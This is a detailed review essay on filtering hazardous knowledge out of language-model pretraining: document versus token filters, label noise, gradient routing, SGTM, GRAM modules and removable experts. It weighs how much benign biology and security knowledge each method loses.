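Kimi K3.1 Pro is hundreds of times larger than the models of O'Brien and colleagues, so a careful comparison would be valuable, but its predecessor, Kimi K3, is a poor baseline. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that Moonshot built both models on the same base and changed mainly the post-training, for which it used far more computing power. The new model therefore started with whatever K3 had already learned about security. A filter applied during post-training could only keep it from learning more, or from practising what it knew.

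Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises major advances in coding. These advances do not establish that the company weakened attack skills without harming ordinary programming, because the additional post-training could have raised coding scores by more than the filter lowered them. Coding scores also do not show whether the model got worse at defensive security work. To find that out, Moonshot would have to compare the model with a second copy of K3 given the same post-training without the filter.

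Few companies will train a second frontier model just to measure a filter's effects. But they could train two much smaller models, one with the filter and one without, as Chen and colleagues did, and publish the scores for each benign subject without releasing any hazardous text.

### The dispute over negative results

Anthropic's later view of filtering is less favourable than the one in the post by Chen and colleagues. Staff who work on preventing misuse have said publicly that removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had a relatively small effect on what models could do in those areas, and that broader filters gave mixed results. They think an effective filter would probably have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. They also expect filtering to achieve less as models increasingly use tools to look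 things up instead of relying on what they learned in training.

O'Brien replied that this account lacks most of the information a reader would need to judge it. The missing information includes how much nearby benign knowledge the models lost for each reduction in dangerous capability, whether the filter was a simple keyword list or had several stages, and whether Anthropic replaced the deleted documents with similar benign ones or tried to repair the losses with further training on safe text. O'Brien also asked whether the tests resembled textbook questions or expert work, and whether Anthropic had run the broad filters at full scale or extrapolated from simpler experiments.

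O'Brien's questions are fair, and the one about replacement text probably matters most for the loss of benign knowledge. A broad filter with no replacements wrongly deletes documents about related science and also lowers the share of science in the remaining text. A developer who tested only that version could easily conclude that biology and weapons knowledge can't be separated. Still, the questions show only that Anthropic's evidence is incomplete, and Anthropic has experience with far more capable models than any in the published comparisons.

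O'Brien has also mentioned negative results from OpenAI, and described them as hard to reconcile with the positive ones. OpenAI's main published experiment on its open-weight models, reported in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), measured how capable gpt-oss could be made in biology and cybersecurity, rather than the effect of filtering. Researchers deliberately trained the model to be as capable as possible in both fields and gave it a web browser for the biology tasks. They then compared it with other open and closed models, and found that it did worse than OpenAI's o3.

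The comparison is a sensible way to estimate the danger of releasing a model, but it can't show what a pretraining filter does, because the models differ in size, training text and much else. The browser also lets a model find facts that a filter removed, so a model could score well even if the filter had kept those facts out of its weights. And tests of dangerous capability don't measure whether a model has lost benign knowledge of biology.

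The published results conflict with Anthropic's pessimism less than they first appear to. Chen and colleagues' filter, aimed at weapons text, left two thirds of the measured hazardous knowledge in place, which is arguably a small effect. O'Brien and colleagues used a much broader filter and removed nearly all of it by one test and up to half by another. Their models lost at most a few points on general benchmarks, but those benchmarks contain little of the advanced biology and chemistry that Anthropic was worried about losing.

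The disagreement is therefore mostly about knowledge that neither experiment measured. O'Brien thinks a filtered model could keep a university-level understanding of biology, which would be enough for nearly all users. He also thinks a developer could train a second version on the deleted text for registered scientists. Anthropic's staff were considering what those scientists would lose if a single model served everyone. Experiments on models with 6.9 billion parameters can't resolve the disagreement because the models are too small.

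## Experiments that vary the threshold, the label noise and the unit removed

Comparing one filtered model with one unfiltered model measures the loss of benign knowledge from only one filter. To see how that loss changes with the threshold, the classifier's accuracy and the size of the unit removed, Rathi and Radford trained several series of models, with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They wanted to remove medicine and keep biology.

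The researchers defined medicine mostly by the topics of the medical exams they planned to use as tests. Virology, immunology, human physiology and medical genetics count as medicine, while epidemiology, psychology and non-medical biochemistry do not. Deleting a sentence that explains how antibodies work therefore counts as correct in this experiment, although a developer worried about weapons would want to keep that sentence. The researchers measured collateral loss only as the loss of biology knowledge outside medicine.

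### How the tokens got their labels

Labelled tokens are harder to find or generate than labelled documents. Rathi and Radford got theirs from the internal activity of another language model, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. When the model reads a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers that mean little individually. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites such a list as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features respond to a recognisable subject. One in Gemma 2 responds to references to health and medical information, and another to research on the drug Galafold.

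The autoencoder had about 16,000 features. One Claude model wrote a description of each feature, and another picked out the medical ones. Rathi and Radford discarded features whose descriptions were a poor fit, which left 600. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it (four standard deviations above their average). They required two because general health features also respond to biochemistry. The label then spread to any neighbouring token where at least one medical feature was active at any level, and kept spreading until nothing changed. This can label the whole phrase "insert the catheter" rather than just its last word.

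Running Gemma 2 over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used these labels to train a smaller classifier, a step called distillation. The classifier consists of two language models of 224 million parameters each, one reading left to right and the other right to left, and a linear probe, which scores each token with a weighted sum of the two models' internal activity. Its F1 score on held-out web pages was 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a probe on ModernBERT.

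Half of the tokens used to train the probe were medical. If the test set was also half medical, and false positives were as common as false negatives, precision would be much lower on ordinary text. In a corpus where one token in ten is medical, only about half of the tokens labelled medical would actually be medical.

### Filtering a passage by document and by token

Here is an invented passage of 57 words:

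> Horseshoe bats roost in the limestone caves above the village, where the temperature barely changes all year. Each female returns to the same ledge every June to raise a single pup. In 2019 a bat bit a caver, and doctors gave her rabies vaccine and antibodies. The colony feeds on moths, which it catches over the river.

A document filter gives the passage a single score. If the score is above the threshold, the filter deletes everything, including 42 words about where bats live, how they breed and what they eat. If the score is lower, the model trains on the medical words too. A token filter can hide only the seven words "doctors gave her rabies vaccine and antibodies".

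Loss masking would leave those seven words in the text as context for the next sentence, while removal would replace them with placeholders. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) distinguishes a token's role as a target for the model to predict from its role as context for later predictions. Masking removes only the first role. In one of the paper's experiments, masking tokens known to be corrupted repaired none of the damage they caused, probably because the model still used them as context.

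A masked word still helps the model learn the words that follow it, but a replaced word does not. For a developer, this is a drawback of masking when the word is hazardous and an advantage when it is a false positive, such as a wrongly masked biology word.

Mixed documents like the bat passage are common. According to Rathi and Radford's classifier, only about 23% of documents in FineWeb-Edu contain no medical tokens, and 37% are more than a tenth medical. Their document filter flagged 18% of documents, so it must have missed at least half of the documents that were more than a tenth medical. About half of the tokens in the flagged documents were not medical. Rathi and Radford count all of these non-medical tokens as false positives, which somewhat overstates the loss, since some are words like "the" that carry no biological information.

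### The sweep from 3% to 50%

Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering in models with 521 million parameters. They varied each classifier's threshold so that the filter removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, trained a model at each setting, and measured its loss on medical papers from PubMed and biology papers from bioRxiv. At any given medical loss, token filtering led to a lower biology loss than document filtering.

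Comparing whole curves is fairer than comparing two filters at one threshold each, because a filter can appear to preserve more benign knowledge only because it removes less data. But Rathi and Radford plot the results without printing values, so it is hard to say how much biology knowledge token filtering preserved. The filters also differed in how their training data was labelled, as well as in the unit they removed. Claude labelled the documents used to train the document classifier, while the autoencoder labelled the tokens used to train the token classifier.

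The biology test could also miss knowledge lost to a consistent labelling error. Before measuring loss, Rathi and Radford used their autoencoder method to remove medical tokens from the biology papers. If the method wrongly labels the word "plasmid" as medical, the filter hides the word throughout the corpus, the model never learns it, and the test skips it.

Glarou and Jaggi rebuilt both filters, also with medicine as the target. They measured how improbable the correct answers to exam questions were under each model, averaged over each answer's tokens. The table gives the increase over an unfiltered model of the same size, so a good filter has low numbers for biology and high numbers for medicine.

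| Parameters | Biology, document filter | Biology, token filter | Medicine, document filter | Medicine, token filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.49 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 2.39 |
| 224 million | 0.30 | 0.61 | 1.24 | 2.47 |
| 521 million | 0.40 | 0.72 | 1.37 | 2.61 |
| 1,030 million | 0.44 | 1.01 | 1.27 | 3.04 |

The token filter harmed biology more than the document filter at every size, but it also removed about twice as much medicine. The increase for medicine was 2.8 to 4.1 times the increase for biology with the document filter and 3.0 to 4.0 times with the token filter, so the two filters were about equally selective.

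This doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford. Removing more medicine usually damages more benign knowledge per unit of medicine removed, so a document filter that removed as much medicine as the token filter would probably have been less selective. However, Glarou and Jaggi tested document filtering at only one cutoff and trained each model only once, so their results don't confirm token filtering's advantage either.

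The apparent damage also depends on the test. In the smallest model, the document filter raised loss on biology abstracts from bioRxiv 1.3 to 1.4 times as much as on medical text from PubMed, depending on the training algorithm. On exam answers, however, the same filter harmed medicine almost three times as much as biology. One possible reason is that abstracts contain more technical terms per sentence than full articles.

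### What the largest models lost

Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models on a further 122,000 examples, mostly multiple-choice questions, so that they could take exams. The filtered models then scored close to chance on two medical exams. On MMLU, the models trained with token filtering scored slightly lower than the unfiltered one in biology but showed no loss in other sciences or non-science subjects.

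The main text reports no noticeable degradation, although the chart's caption mentions a slight drop in biology. MMLU has so few biology questions that a gap of less than about 6.5 points could be chance. Still, false positives near the border of medicine would lower scores in the nearest subject and not in those further away. The model trained with document filtering did about as well on the benign subjects, but it had kept more medical knowledge.

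The difference in medical knowledge is clear when the models write their own answers. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with document filtering listed *Salmonella*, undercooked meat and other sources of food poisoning. The model trained with loss masking attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media. All the models followed ordinary non-medical instructions about equally well.

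Document filtering caused a problem with benign requests that these scores did not show. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else, the one trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The models trained with token filtering rarely refused ordinary requests. The problem was much smaller when a refusal was a single special token instead of a sentence, so it may depend on the details of the training.

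Rathi and Radford think that models trained with token filtering learn when to refuse by distinguishing words they were trained on from words they weren't. If so, a model might refuse questions about a harmless term that the filter often hid by mistake, because the term would look like an untrained word. Labelling errors could then cause unnecessary refusals as well as missing knowledge.

### Aggressive filters and model size

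Removing medical text from the training data became more effective as the models grew. Rathi and Radford measure this by how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered model does. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, this was less than a 7,000th of the computing power used to train it with token removal, and about a 30th with document filtering.

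Size also matters to their argument that a large model can tolerate an imprecise filter with a very low threshold. If a corpus contains 1 billion tokens of medicine and 10 billion of biology, an aggressive filter that removes 99.5% of the medicine and 60% of the biology leaves 5 million tokens of medicine and 4 billion of biology. A large model can still learn a lot of biology from what remains, but not much medicine.

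The formula that Marosi and Antal tested on chess gives a rough idea of the effect, although applying it to biology is an extrapolation. Suppose the unfiltered model answers a question correctly with 90% probability and the rest of the corpus teaches very little about it (τ = 0.015). Losing 60% of the relevant text lowers the probability to 79%, and losing 99.5% lowers it to 15%.

A real classifier that removed 60% of biology text would do so unevenly, taking perhaps 20% of the text on pollination and 97% of the text on viruses in sheep. By the same formula, the probability of a right answer about sheep viruses would fall to 29%. A bigger model may learn more from the remaining 3%, but it can't learn facts that appeared only in the removed text.

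To test the argument, Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 521 million parameters with loss masking at several thresholds. With enough scale, more aggressive filters brought models closer to the goal of high medical loss and low benign loss, but they also made performance worse in general. The prediction that a large enough model will recover what it loses therefore goes beyond the sizes they tested. Even if it is right, the developer has to use extra computing power to regain biology that a more precise filter would have left in.

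Some of the loss of benign knowledge may come from how many tokens the filter masks, regardless of which ones. Processing masked tokens uses computing power, but the model isn't trained to predict them. Masking half of all tokens therefore leaves about half as much training for the same computing power. Training another model with the same share of tokens masked at random would help separate this effect from the loss of particular knowledge.

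The loss of benign knowledge also depends on how much unused text is available. A developer training a small model can replace what the filter removed with unused pages, but this isn't possible for a developer who already uses nearly all the good text on a subject, whatever the model's size.

Glarou and Jaggi set their 20% cutoff with a similar aim. It removed 99% of medical documents in their test set, at a precision of 45%. The threshold that maximised F1 would have left 15% of medical documents in the corpus. They say they did not systematically vary classifier quality, so it is still unclear how sensitive their results are to false positives.

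### Random label errors

Rathi and Radford also tested worse labels directly. They took the labels from their best classifier and flipped each one with probability *r*, so that some medical tokens became benign and some benign tokens became medical. The classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels 11% of the time, so the total error rate after flipping was

1 − 0.89(1 − *r*) − 0.11*r*

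which is about 19% when *r* is 10%. They then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered text. Even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective at removing medicine, while further errors mattered less and less.

This experiment can't show how much benign knowledge a model loses to false positives alone, because flipping labels also creates false negatives. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 tokens have a medical label. With *r* at 10%, ten of those tokens lose their label and 90 of the other 900 gain one, so the filter removes 180 tokens instead of 100. Measured against the original labels, recall falls from 100% to 90% and precision from 100% to 50%.

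The ten false negatives probably explain most of the weaker effect on medicine. They could also hide some of the damage to biology, because medical text contains a good deal of biology. A biology test would show only the net change if the ten missed tokens slightly improved the model's biology and the loss of the 90 wrongly removed tokens made it worse.

Real classifiers also tend to mislabel the same words repeatedly, so their errors do more damage to a small field than random errors do.

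Rathi and Radford's other experiments don't isolate false positives either. Lowering a threshold adds false positives but also removes false negatives. Rathi and Radford also compared better and worse classifiers, each set to remove exactly 20% of tokens, and found that the better classifiers made better filters. But when the amount removed is fixed, every extra false positive takes the place of a hazardous token, which becomes a false negative.

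### Studies that separate the two errors

A cleaner experiment would keep the labels on hazardous text fixed and add false positives in controlled amounts. One version would add them at random across benign text, and another would put them all in one benign field, such as veterinary virology. The developer would replace the removed text in the same way each time and test the model's knowledge of each field separately. No published study of hazard filtering appears to have done this, though researchers have run similar experiments in other areas.

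*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) varies the two errors separately for inoculation prompting, in which a developer marks training examples that show an unwanted trait with a prompt asking for it, so that the model is less likely to show the trait without the prompt. With perfect marking, the trait still leaked through about 22% of the time. Failing to mark half of the unwanted examples raised leakage by 37 percentage points, whereas wrongly marking half of the benign examples lowered it by about two points. This small drop does not show that false positives are harmless, because leakage does not measure what the model failed to learn from the wrongly marked examples. The same design would need a test of benign knowledge to answer the question about filtering.

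Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise Masking*, measured that kind of loss when masking private information in computer code. They masked tokens that a reference model predicted poorly, assuming that passwords and account numbers are hard to predict. At each threshold, they recorded the share of private tokens the mask covered and the share of other tokens it covered by mistake. Leakage was generally lower when the mask covered more of the private tokens, and code quality was generally worse when it covered more of the other tokens.

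But both shares rise together as the threshold changes, so these trends don't fully isolate the effect of false positives. Tyagi and colleagues also trained models with an ideal mask that covered only the private tokens. Comparing that mask with one that covers about 98% of private tokens, along with some ordinary code, comes close to measuring the effect of false positives alone. The scores for writing code after fine-tuning were noisy, and the team decline to interpret small differences between thresholds.

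The random-mask control was more informative. In one fine-tuning experiment, the strongest mask reduced the fraction of private values that an attacker could extract from 66% to 2%, while masking the same number of tokens at random left it between 66% and 80%. Tests of hazard filters could use the same control. False positives may matter less when masking surprising text, which is sometimes gibberish, than in hazard filtering, where they are often technical writing that the model needs.

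Token filtering has had little testing outside medicine. *Bergson* (2026), which presents a software library for tracing what a model learned from which text, includes a small test in biosecurity. The researchers fine-tuned a filtered model from O'Brien and colleagues, mostly on hazardous WMDP papers, and estimated how much each token contributed to its answers. Filtering tokens by these estimates raised the model's loss on hazardous questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random filtering. This suggests that a filter could remove fewer tokens if it chose them by their effect on the model instead of by their topic. These figures don't measure the effect on benign biology, which could be large if the most influential tokens are important for both hazardous and benign biology.

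In computer security, Lee and colleagues tested a related method at the sentence level. They put a marker before hazardous sentences and trained the model to answer hazardous questions only when the marker was present. This method preserved more benign ability than the unlearning and refusal methods they compared it with, at the same accuracy on hazardous questions. But the model still learns from the marked sentences, so the result doesn't show how much benign ability the model would lose if they were deleted. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities as closely intertwined as attacking and defending computer systems.

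Token filtering probably has a smaller advantage in security than in medicine. In the bat passage, the medical words are separate from the biological ones. But a security report might explain that a program copies a user's input into memory without checking its length, and that the repair adds the check. An attacker and a defender would learn from the same sentence, so even a token filter has to remove it for both or keep it for both.

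## Gradient routing, removable modules and adapters

Instead of removing hazard-labelled text from the training data, as a filter does, gradient routing trains only one part of the network on it. The developer can delete that part before release, or keep it for users with a legitimate need for its knowledge. Benign text with a hazard label goes to the same part as hazardous text, so most users still lose the benign knowledge. Routing can help mainly by letting the developer leave doubtful text unlabelled.

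### Teaching only part of a network

After a model processes a batch of text, the training software calculates the gradient, which measures how a small change to each parameter would affect the prediction error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiplied parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the text. In the simplest case, the mask is 1 for the parts of the network that should learn from the text and 0 for the rest. The whole network still helps predict the text.

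One test of gradient routing used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about 20% of the data. The researchers added extra neurons to the model, routed the gradients from selected tokens in those stories to the new neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. A few more training steps on other stories repaired the damage from the deletion.

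When some of the forest stories had no label, routing removed more knowledge of forests than filtering did. But it also made the model worse at the stories it was supposed to keep, in proportion to the amount of text routed. Broad labels cause more text to be routed, so they would probably make a model worse in general, as well as removing whatever the mislabelled text taught.

Cloud and colleagues attribute the method's success with missing labels to an effect they call absorption. Labelled text trains the chosen neurons to handle a subject. Those neurons then help predict unlabelled text on that subject, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

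In another experiment, researchers routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of a model's internal activity. After training, that dimension was also associated with Oregon, Colorado and Texas, which they had not routed. This spread is useful when a labeller has missed related hazardous text, but it is a problem for a developer who wants to remove California and keep Oregon.

They also tried to remove virology from a model with 0.7 billion parameters by routing 20 tokens. Some were specific, such as "influenza" and "herpes", but the list also included "DNA", "cell", "tumor" and "vaccine". After deleting the chosen neurons, they repaired the model with ordinary web text and then retrained it on two hazardous papers. Its loss was still 0.18 higher than before on WMDP's hazardous biology papers, compared with 0.03 on web text. Neither figure measures how much benign knowledge of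 cell biology or cancer research the model lost.

### The three labels of SGTM

Shilov and colleagues developed a version of gradient routing called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. It sets aside a few parameters in every layer for the knowledge to be removed. In their Wikipedia model, these were one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units. The table shows how training treats each kind of text.

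| Label | Parameters used to predict the text | Parameters that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Forget | All | Removable only |
| Retain | Permanent only | Permanent only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The forget label is a hazard label. The retain label is for text confidently judged benign. Training switches off the removable parameters on this text, so the model learns to work without them. All other text is unlabelled, and the model trains on it as usual. After training, the developer sets the removable parameters to zero.

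With the simplest training algorithm, each parameter θ changes by

−η · *m* · ∂*L*/∂θ

where *L* is the prediction error, η sets the size of the step, and *m* is 0 for permanent parameters on forget text and 1 otherwise. Cloud and colleagues had instead masked the signals passing between layers, which disturbs the learning of other parameters and lets some forget text reach the permanent ones. On Wikipedia, a model trained with that older method finished at about the level a filtered model had reached after 20% of its training.

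Suppose a paper on distemper in dogs gets a forget label by mistake. The whole network predicts the paper's words, but training on them updates only the removable parameters. When the developer sets those parameters to zero, the model loses what it learned from the paper. The result is about the same as if a filter had deleted the paper before training, except that the developer has also spent compute training on it.

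Absorption could make the loss larger. If several distemper papers have a forget label, the removable parameters become good at predicting text about distemper. They may then take over some of the learning from correctly unlabelled distemper papers, and the model would lose that learning too when they are removed. This is an inference from how the method handles hazardous text that was left unlabelled, and the experiments did not test it. Giving some distemper papers a retain label would limit the damage, because the permanent parameters have to predict those papers without help from the removable ones.

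If the distemper paper is unlabelled, the whole network can learn from it, and what the permanent parameters learn remains after the removable ones are deleted. With a filter, leaving doubtful text unlabelled would be reckless, because some of it is hazardous and the model would learn from it normally. SGTM reduces that risk. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model learned as much from those 144 million tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000. This ratio, which they call leakage, was about 0.7%. It stayed at or below 2% even when 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models.

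A developer could therefore use a high threshold for the forget label. Suppose a classifier gives 2,000 documents a score above 0.9, of which 1,600 are hazardous, and 3,000 documents a score between 0.3 and 0.9, of which 600 are hazardous. A filter with a threshold of 0.3 deletes 2,800 benign documents. SGTM with a threshold of 0.9 wrongly routes only 400. It leaves 600 hazardous documents unlabelled, but with 2% leakage the final model would learn only as much from them as it normally would from 12 documents.

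That calculation is optimistic for biology. Spanish and English have different vocabularies, so a network can easily separate them, but a paper on dog distemper shares most of its concepts with a paper on a dangerous human virus. Shilov and colleagues also chose at random which benign documents to leave unlabelled, instead of using that category for doubtful text.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

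The Wikipedia experiment is a better test of the effect on neighbouring subjects. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which deletes only biology, and a strict filter, which also deletes the neighbouring subjects.

They plot the losses and convert them into compute penalties. A penalty of 38% means an unfiltered model could reach the same loss with 38% less compute. A negative penalty means the unfiltered model would need more.

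| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (to be removed) | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history and society | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The two filters show how much damage over-broad labels can do. Deleting the three neighbouring subjects raised the penalty on biology by only one percentage point, but raised the penalty on those subjects from 7% to 67%.

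SGTM used the same labels as the weak filter, so no article classed as medicine, chemistry or environment had a forget label. Its penalty on those subjects was still 38%, more than five times the weak filter's. Some of this loss is intended, because articles about medicine contain biology, which SGTM is supposed to keep the model from learning. Some is probably benign medicine and chemistry knowledge that the removable parameters absorbed. The test measures whole articles, so it can't separate the two.

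Shilov and colleagues conclude that SGTM offers a better trade-off than either filter. They compare models at equal loss on the benign subjects, which matches the finished SGTM model with filtered models from earlier in their training. In every such comparison, SGTM has removed more biology. But a developer with a fixed budget would compare finished models, and the weak filter's finished model predicts medicine and chemistry better than SGTM's. SGTM could still be worth that disadvantage if the target were dangerous, because its finished model predicts biology only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1% of the computing power, compared with 5% for the weak filter.

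On general subjects, SGTM's penalty is 5% in the detailed results and 6% elsewhere in the paper. The gap between SGTM and the filtered models is larger than this penalty because the replacement text improved those models.

SGTM was as hard to reverse as strict filtering and lost much less knowledge of the neighbouring subjects. Both models needed 350 steps of further training on a half-biology mixture to predict biology as well as the unfiltered model, compared with 325 for the weak filter. The team found the same pattern when they repeated the comparison with military articles as the target and history, biography and transport as the neighbours.

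### One module for each domain

A developer may want to restrict several kinds of knowledge separately, so that a virology laboratory doesn't also receive knowledge of cyberattacks. Roland and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, for this purpose. GRAM adds one small module per restricted domain to each layer, next to a large core that is always active. The layer's output is

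core(*h*) + *m*₁ · module₁(*h*) + *m*₂ · module₂(*h*) + …

where *h* is the layer's input and each *m* is 1 if that module is switched on and 0 if it is off.

When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module predict it together. The module always learns from the text, and the core learns from it with a set probability. When the model trains on general text, the core always learns, and a random module is sometimes turned on so that the core learns to work with modules both on and off.

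The probability that labelled text also updates the core determines how much benign knowledge a false positive removes from the core. If the probability is 0, a benign paper labelled as virology updates only the module. If it is 0.5, about half of the training steps on such papers also update the core, so users without the module keep some of that knowledge. But about half of the training steps on papers that really are hazardous then update the core too.

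Roland and colleagues varied this probability in a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with four of the 48 story topics restricted. They report performance as a compute ratio, where 1 matches a model trained normally on all the data. Raising the probability from 0 to 1 improved the ratio on general stories from 0.90 to 0.97, but it also raised the ratio on restricted topics, with their modules off, from 0.69 to 0.89, a gain nearly three times as large. A developer therefore can't use this setting to recover knowledge from wrongly labelled text without also recovering hazardous knowledge. The team recommend values between 0.3 and 0.5.

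The more realistic GRAM experiment used models with 800 million parameters and a probability of 0.5. The core text was 16 billion tokens of web pages, computer code and general scientific papers. Each of the four restricted domains (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp) had about 40 million tokens. GRAM nearly matched five separately filtered models on general text and on the restricted domains, whether their modules were on or off, with a fifth of the training compute. With the virology module on, the compute ratio for virology was about 0.98.

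The labels in this experiment were deliberately broad. Every paper in the virology collection went to the virology module, including any on vaccines, while web pages about viruses counted as general text. The high score on general text shows that the core performed well overall, but the core could still have lost knowledge of immunology.

The team then trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. General performance stayed close to that of the unfiltered models, as did performance on virology with the module on. As the models grew, the compute ratio fell for domains whose GRAM modules were off, and it also fell with filtering. Roland and colleagues add that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones in absolute terms.

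The widening gap is desirable for hazardous knowledge, but if a benign speciality shares the hazard label, users of a large model would be further behind users of an unfiltered model of the same size. GRAM's virology result at 5 billion parameters with the module on deserves less weight, because it was unusually good and the team attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients during training.

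### Adapters on a filtered base

The adapters that Roland and colleagues trained on a filtered base model provide similar control without changing how the base model learns. They used LoRA, a standard method that adds a pair of thin matrices to existing layers and trains only those matrices. They mixed domain text with core text during this training.

Users without the adapter lose everything the model would have learned from a mislabelled paper, whereas GRAM lets some of it reach the core. This difference had little effect at 800 million parameters, where the adapters performed about as well as GRAM on general text, restored domains and removed domains. At the other sizes, the adapters' results were also about as close to those of filtering as GRAM's were.

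GRAM modules combined better than adapters when a user needed several domains at once. Virology performance was the same with all four GRAM modules on as with the virology module alone, but turning on all four adapters lowered performance in every category. With adapters, a laboratory cleared for both virology and cybersecurity might therefore get a worse virology model than one cleared only for virology. The team don't know why GRAM modules combine better.

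### Missing labels are not wrong labels

In the main experiments, the evidence that gradient routing tolerates labelling errors is limited to false negatives. Cloud and colleagues left some forest stories unlabelled, and Shilov and colleagues did the same with Spanish stories.

Roland and colleagues removed the labels from a random half of the training text, both general and restricted, for a model with 400 million parameters. Filtering and adapters treated the unlabelled half as general text, while GRAM trained the core and every module on it. GRAM was much better at removing restricted knowledge learned from the unlabelled text. With its modules off, the compute ratio for restricted domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters.

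GRAM scored slightly lower than the alternatives on general text, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. This may be because some of what the model learned from unlabelled benign text ended up in the modules, although the team also made the core 5% smaller for this test. No benign text was labelled as virology, so the experiment tests the effect of missing labels and doesn't estimate the damage from labelling too much.

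A model trained with perfect filtering scored 0.92 on general text, lower than the models that had learned from unlabelled text on virology, nuclear physics and the other restricted subjects. Roland and colleagues suggest that the restricted text also teaches things useful elsewhere. This is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the restricted text was only 1% of the corpus and the filtered 800-million-parameter models scored 0.99.

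The exception is an appendix in which Shilov and colleagues varied both the share of Spanish stories correctly labeled "forget" and the share of English stories wrongly given that label. They trained models with SGTM and with filtering at each combination. SGTM had a higher loss on English than filtering across most of the range. The difference was largest when the labels were accurate and shrank as they got worse.

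This suggests that false positives don't hurt SGTM more than they hurt filtering, but it is weak evidence that SGTM protects benign text. The results show only the difference between the methods, so both could have lost much of their English. The filtered models also trained on less text as false positives increased, because the team did not replace what they deleted. The mislabelled stories were a random sample of simple English stories, so the models could still learn the same words from thousands of similar ones, whereas a biology classifier might mislabel nearly every paper on one animal disease.

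Roland and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap in GRAM by listing non-random label errors as a question for future research.

### Removable experts in finished models

SGTM and GRAM require training a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to models that are already trained. Its method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. Jin, Ma and colleagues used Qwen3.5 (35 billion parameters), Intern-S2 and Gemma 4, which are far larger than the models in the other routing experiments.

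In each layer, they found the eight experts that the router chose most often for hazardous text relative to general text, copied them, and weakened the originals. They then trained the model on WMDP's hazardous papers and on general web text, letting hazardous text change only the copies and general text change only the original experts. The router learned to send hazardous tokens to the copies. Finally, they deleted the copies and suppressed the remaining hazardous knowledge with a short round of unlearning.

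On Qwen3.5, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 83.2% to 32.4%. MMLU fell by 5.2 points compared with the original model, from 82.4% to 77.2%. The paper's summary gives the change in MMLU as less than three points, but that figure compares the model with and without the added experts.

Most of that drop came from MMLU's ten biology and health subjects, as the next table shows. The further training used 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data without life science.

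| Model | Biology and health, original | After removal | After further training | Other subjects, original | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 86.9% | 66.9% | 72.8% | 81.7% | 79.0% |
| Intern-S2 | 88.7% | 68.2% | 76.8% | 84.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 4 | 81.5% | 59.8% | 66.5% | 73.1% | 70.3% |

The ten subjects contain about 2,100 questions, enough to measure a difference to within about 2.5 points. A fall of 20 to 22 points is therefore far larger than the noise. The models lost about a third of their margin above guessing on benign biology and medicine. When the team targeted cybersecurity instead, accuracy fell by 15 to 23 points in MMLU's four computer science subjects and by less than two points in other subjects.

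The hazard labels may have caused part of the loss of benign knowledge. They covered whole papers, so even the many passages that Lee and colleagues had scored as not hazardous trained the router to send tokens to the removable experts. But Jin and colleagues did not vary the labels, so their results don't show how much of that knowledge narrower labels would have preserved.

On Intern-S2, REX suppressed hazardous knowledge more durably than unlearning alone but did far more damage to benign knowledge of biology. The comparison applied the same round of unlearning to the original model without adding or deleting any experts. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell almost as far, to 33.3% compared with 29.6% for REX, while accuracy on biology and health was 85.8% compared with 68.2%. By those scores alone, unlearning without removing experts was the better method. But after further training,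 accuracy on hazardous questions returned to 81.0% in the model treated only with unlearning, compared with 55.0% in the model treated with REX.

### Giving the knowledge back

Unlike filtering alone, removable parts let developers give vetted users the full model, including benign knowledge that was labeled hazardous. How well this works depends on how much the removable part has learned.

With SGTM's default settings, the model learned biology poorly even with the removable parameters in place. Its compute penalty was 85%, because so few parameters had been allowed to learn from biology articles. Shilov and colleagues reduced this to 30% by enlarging the removable part and letting biology text change some shared parameters. These changes also weakened removal, lowering the penalty on biology after deletion from 99% to 88%.

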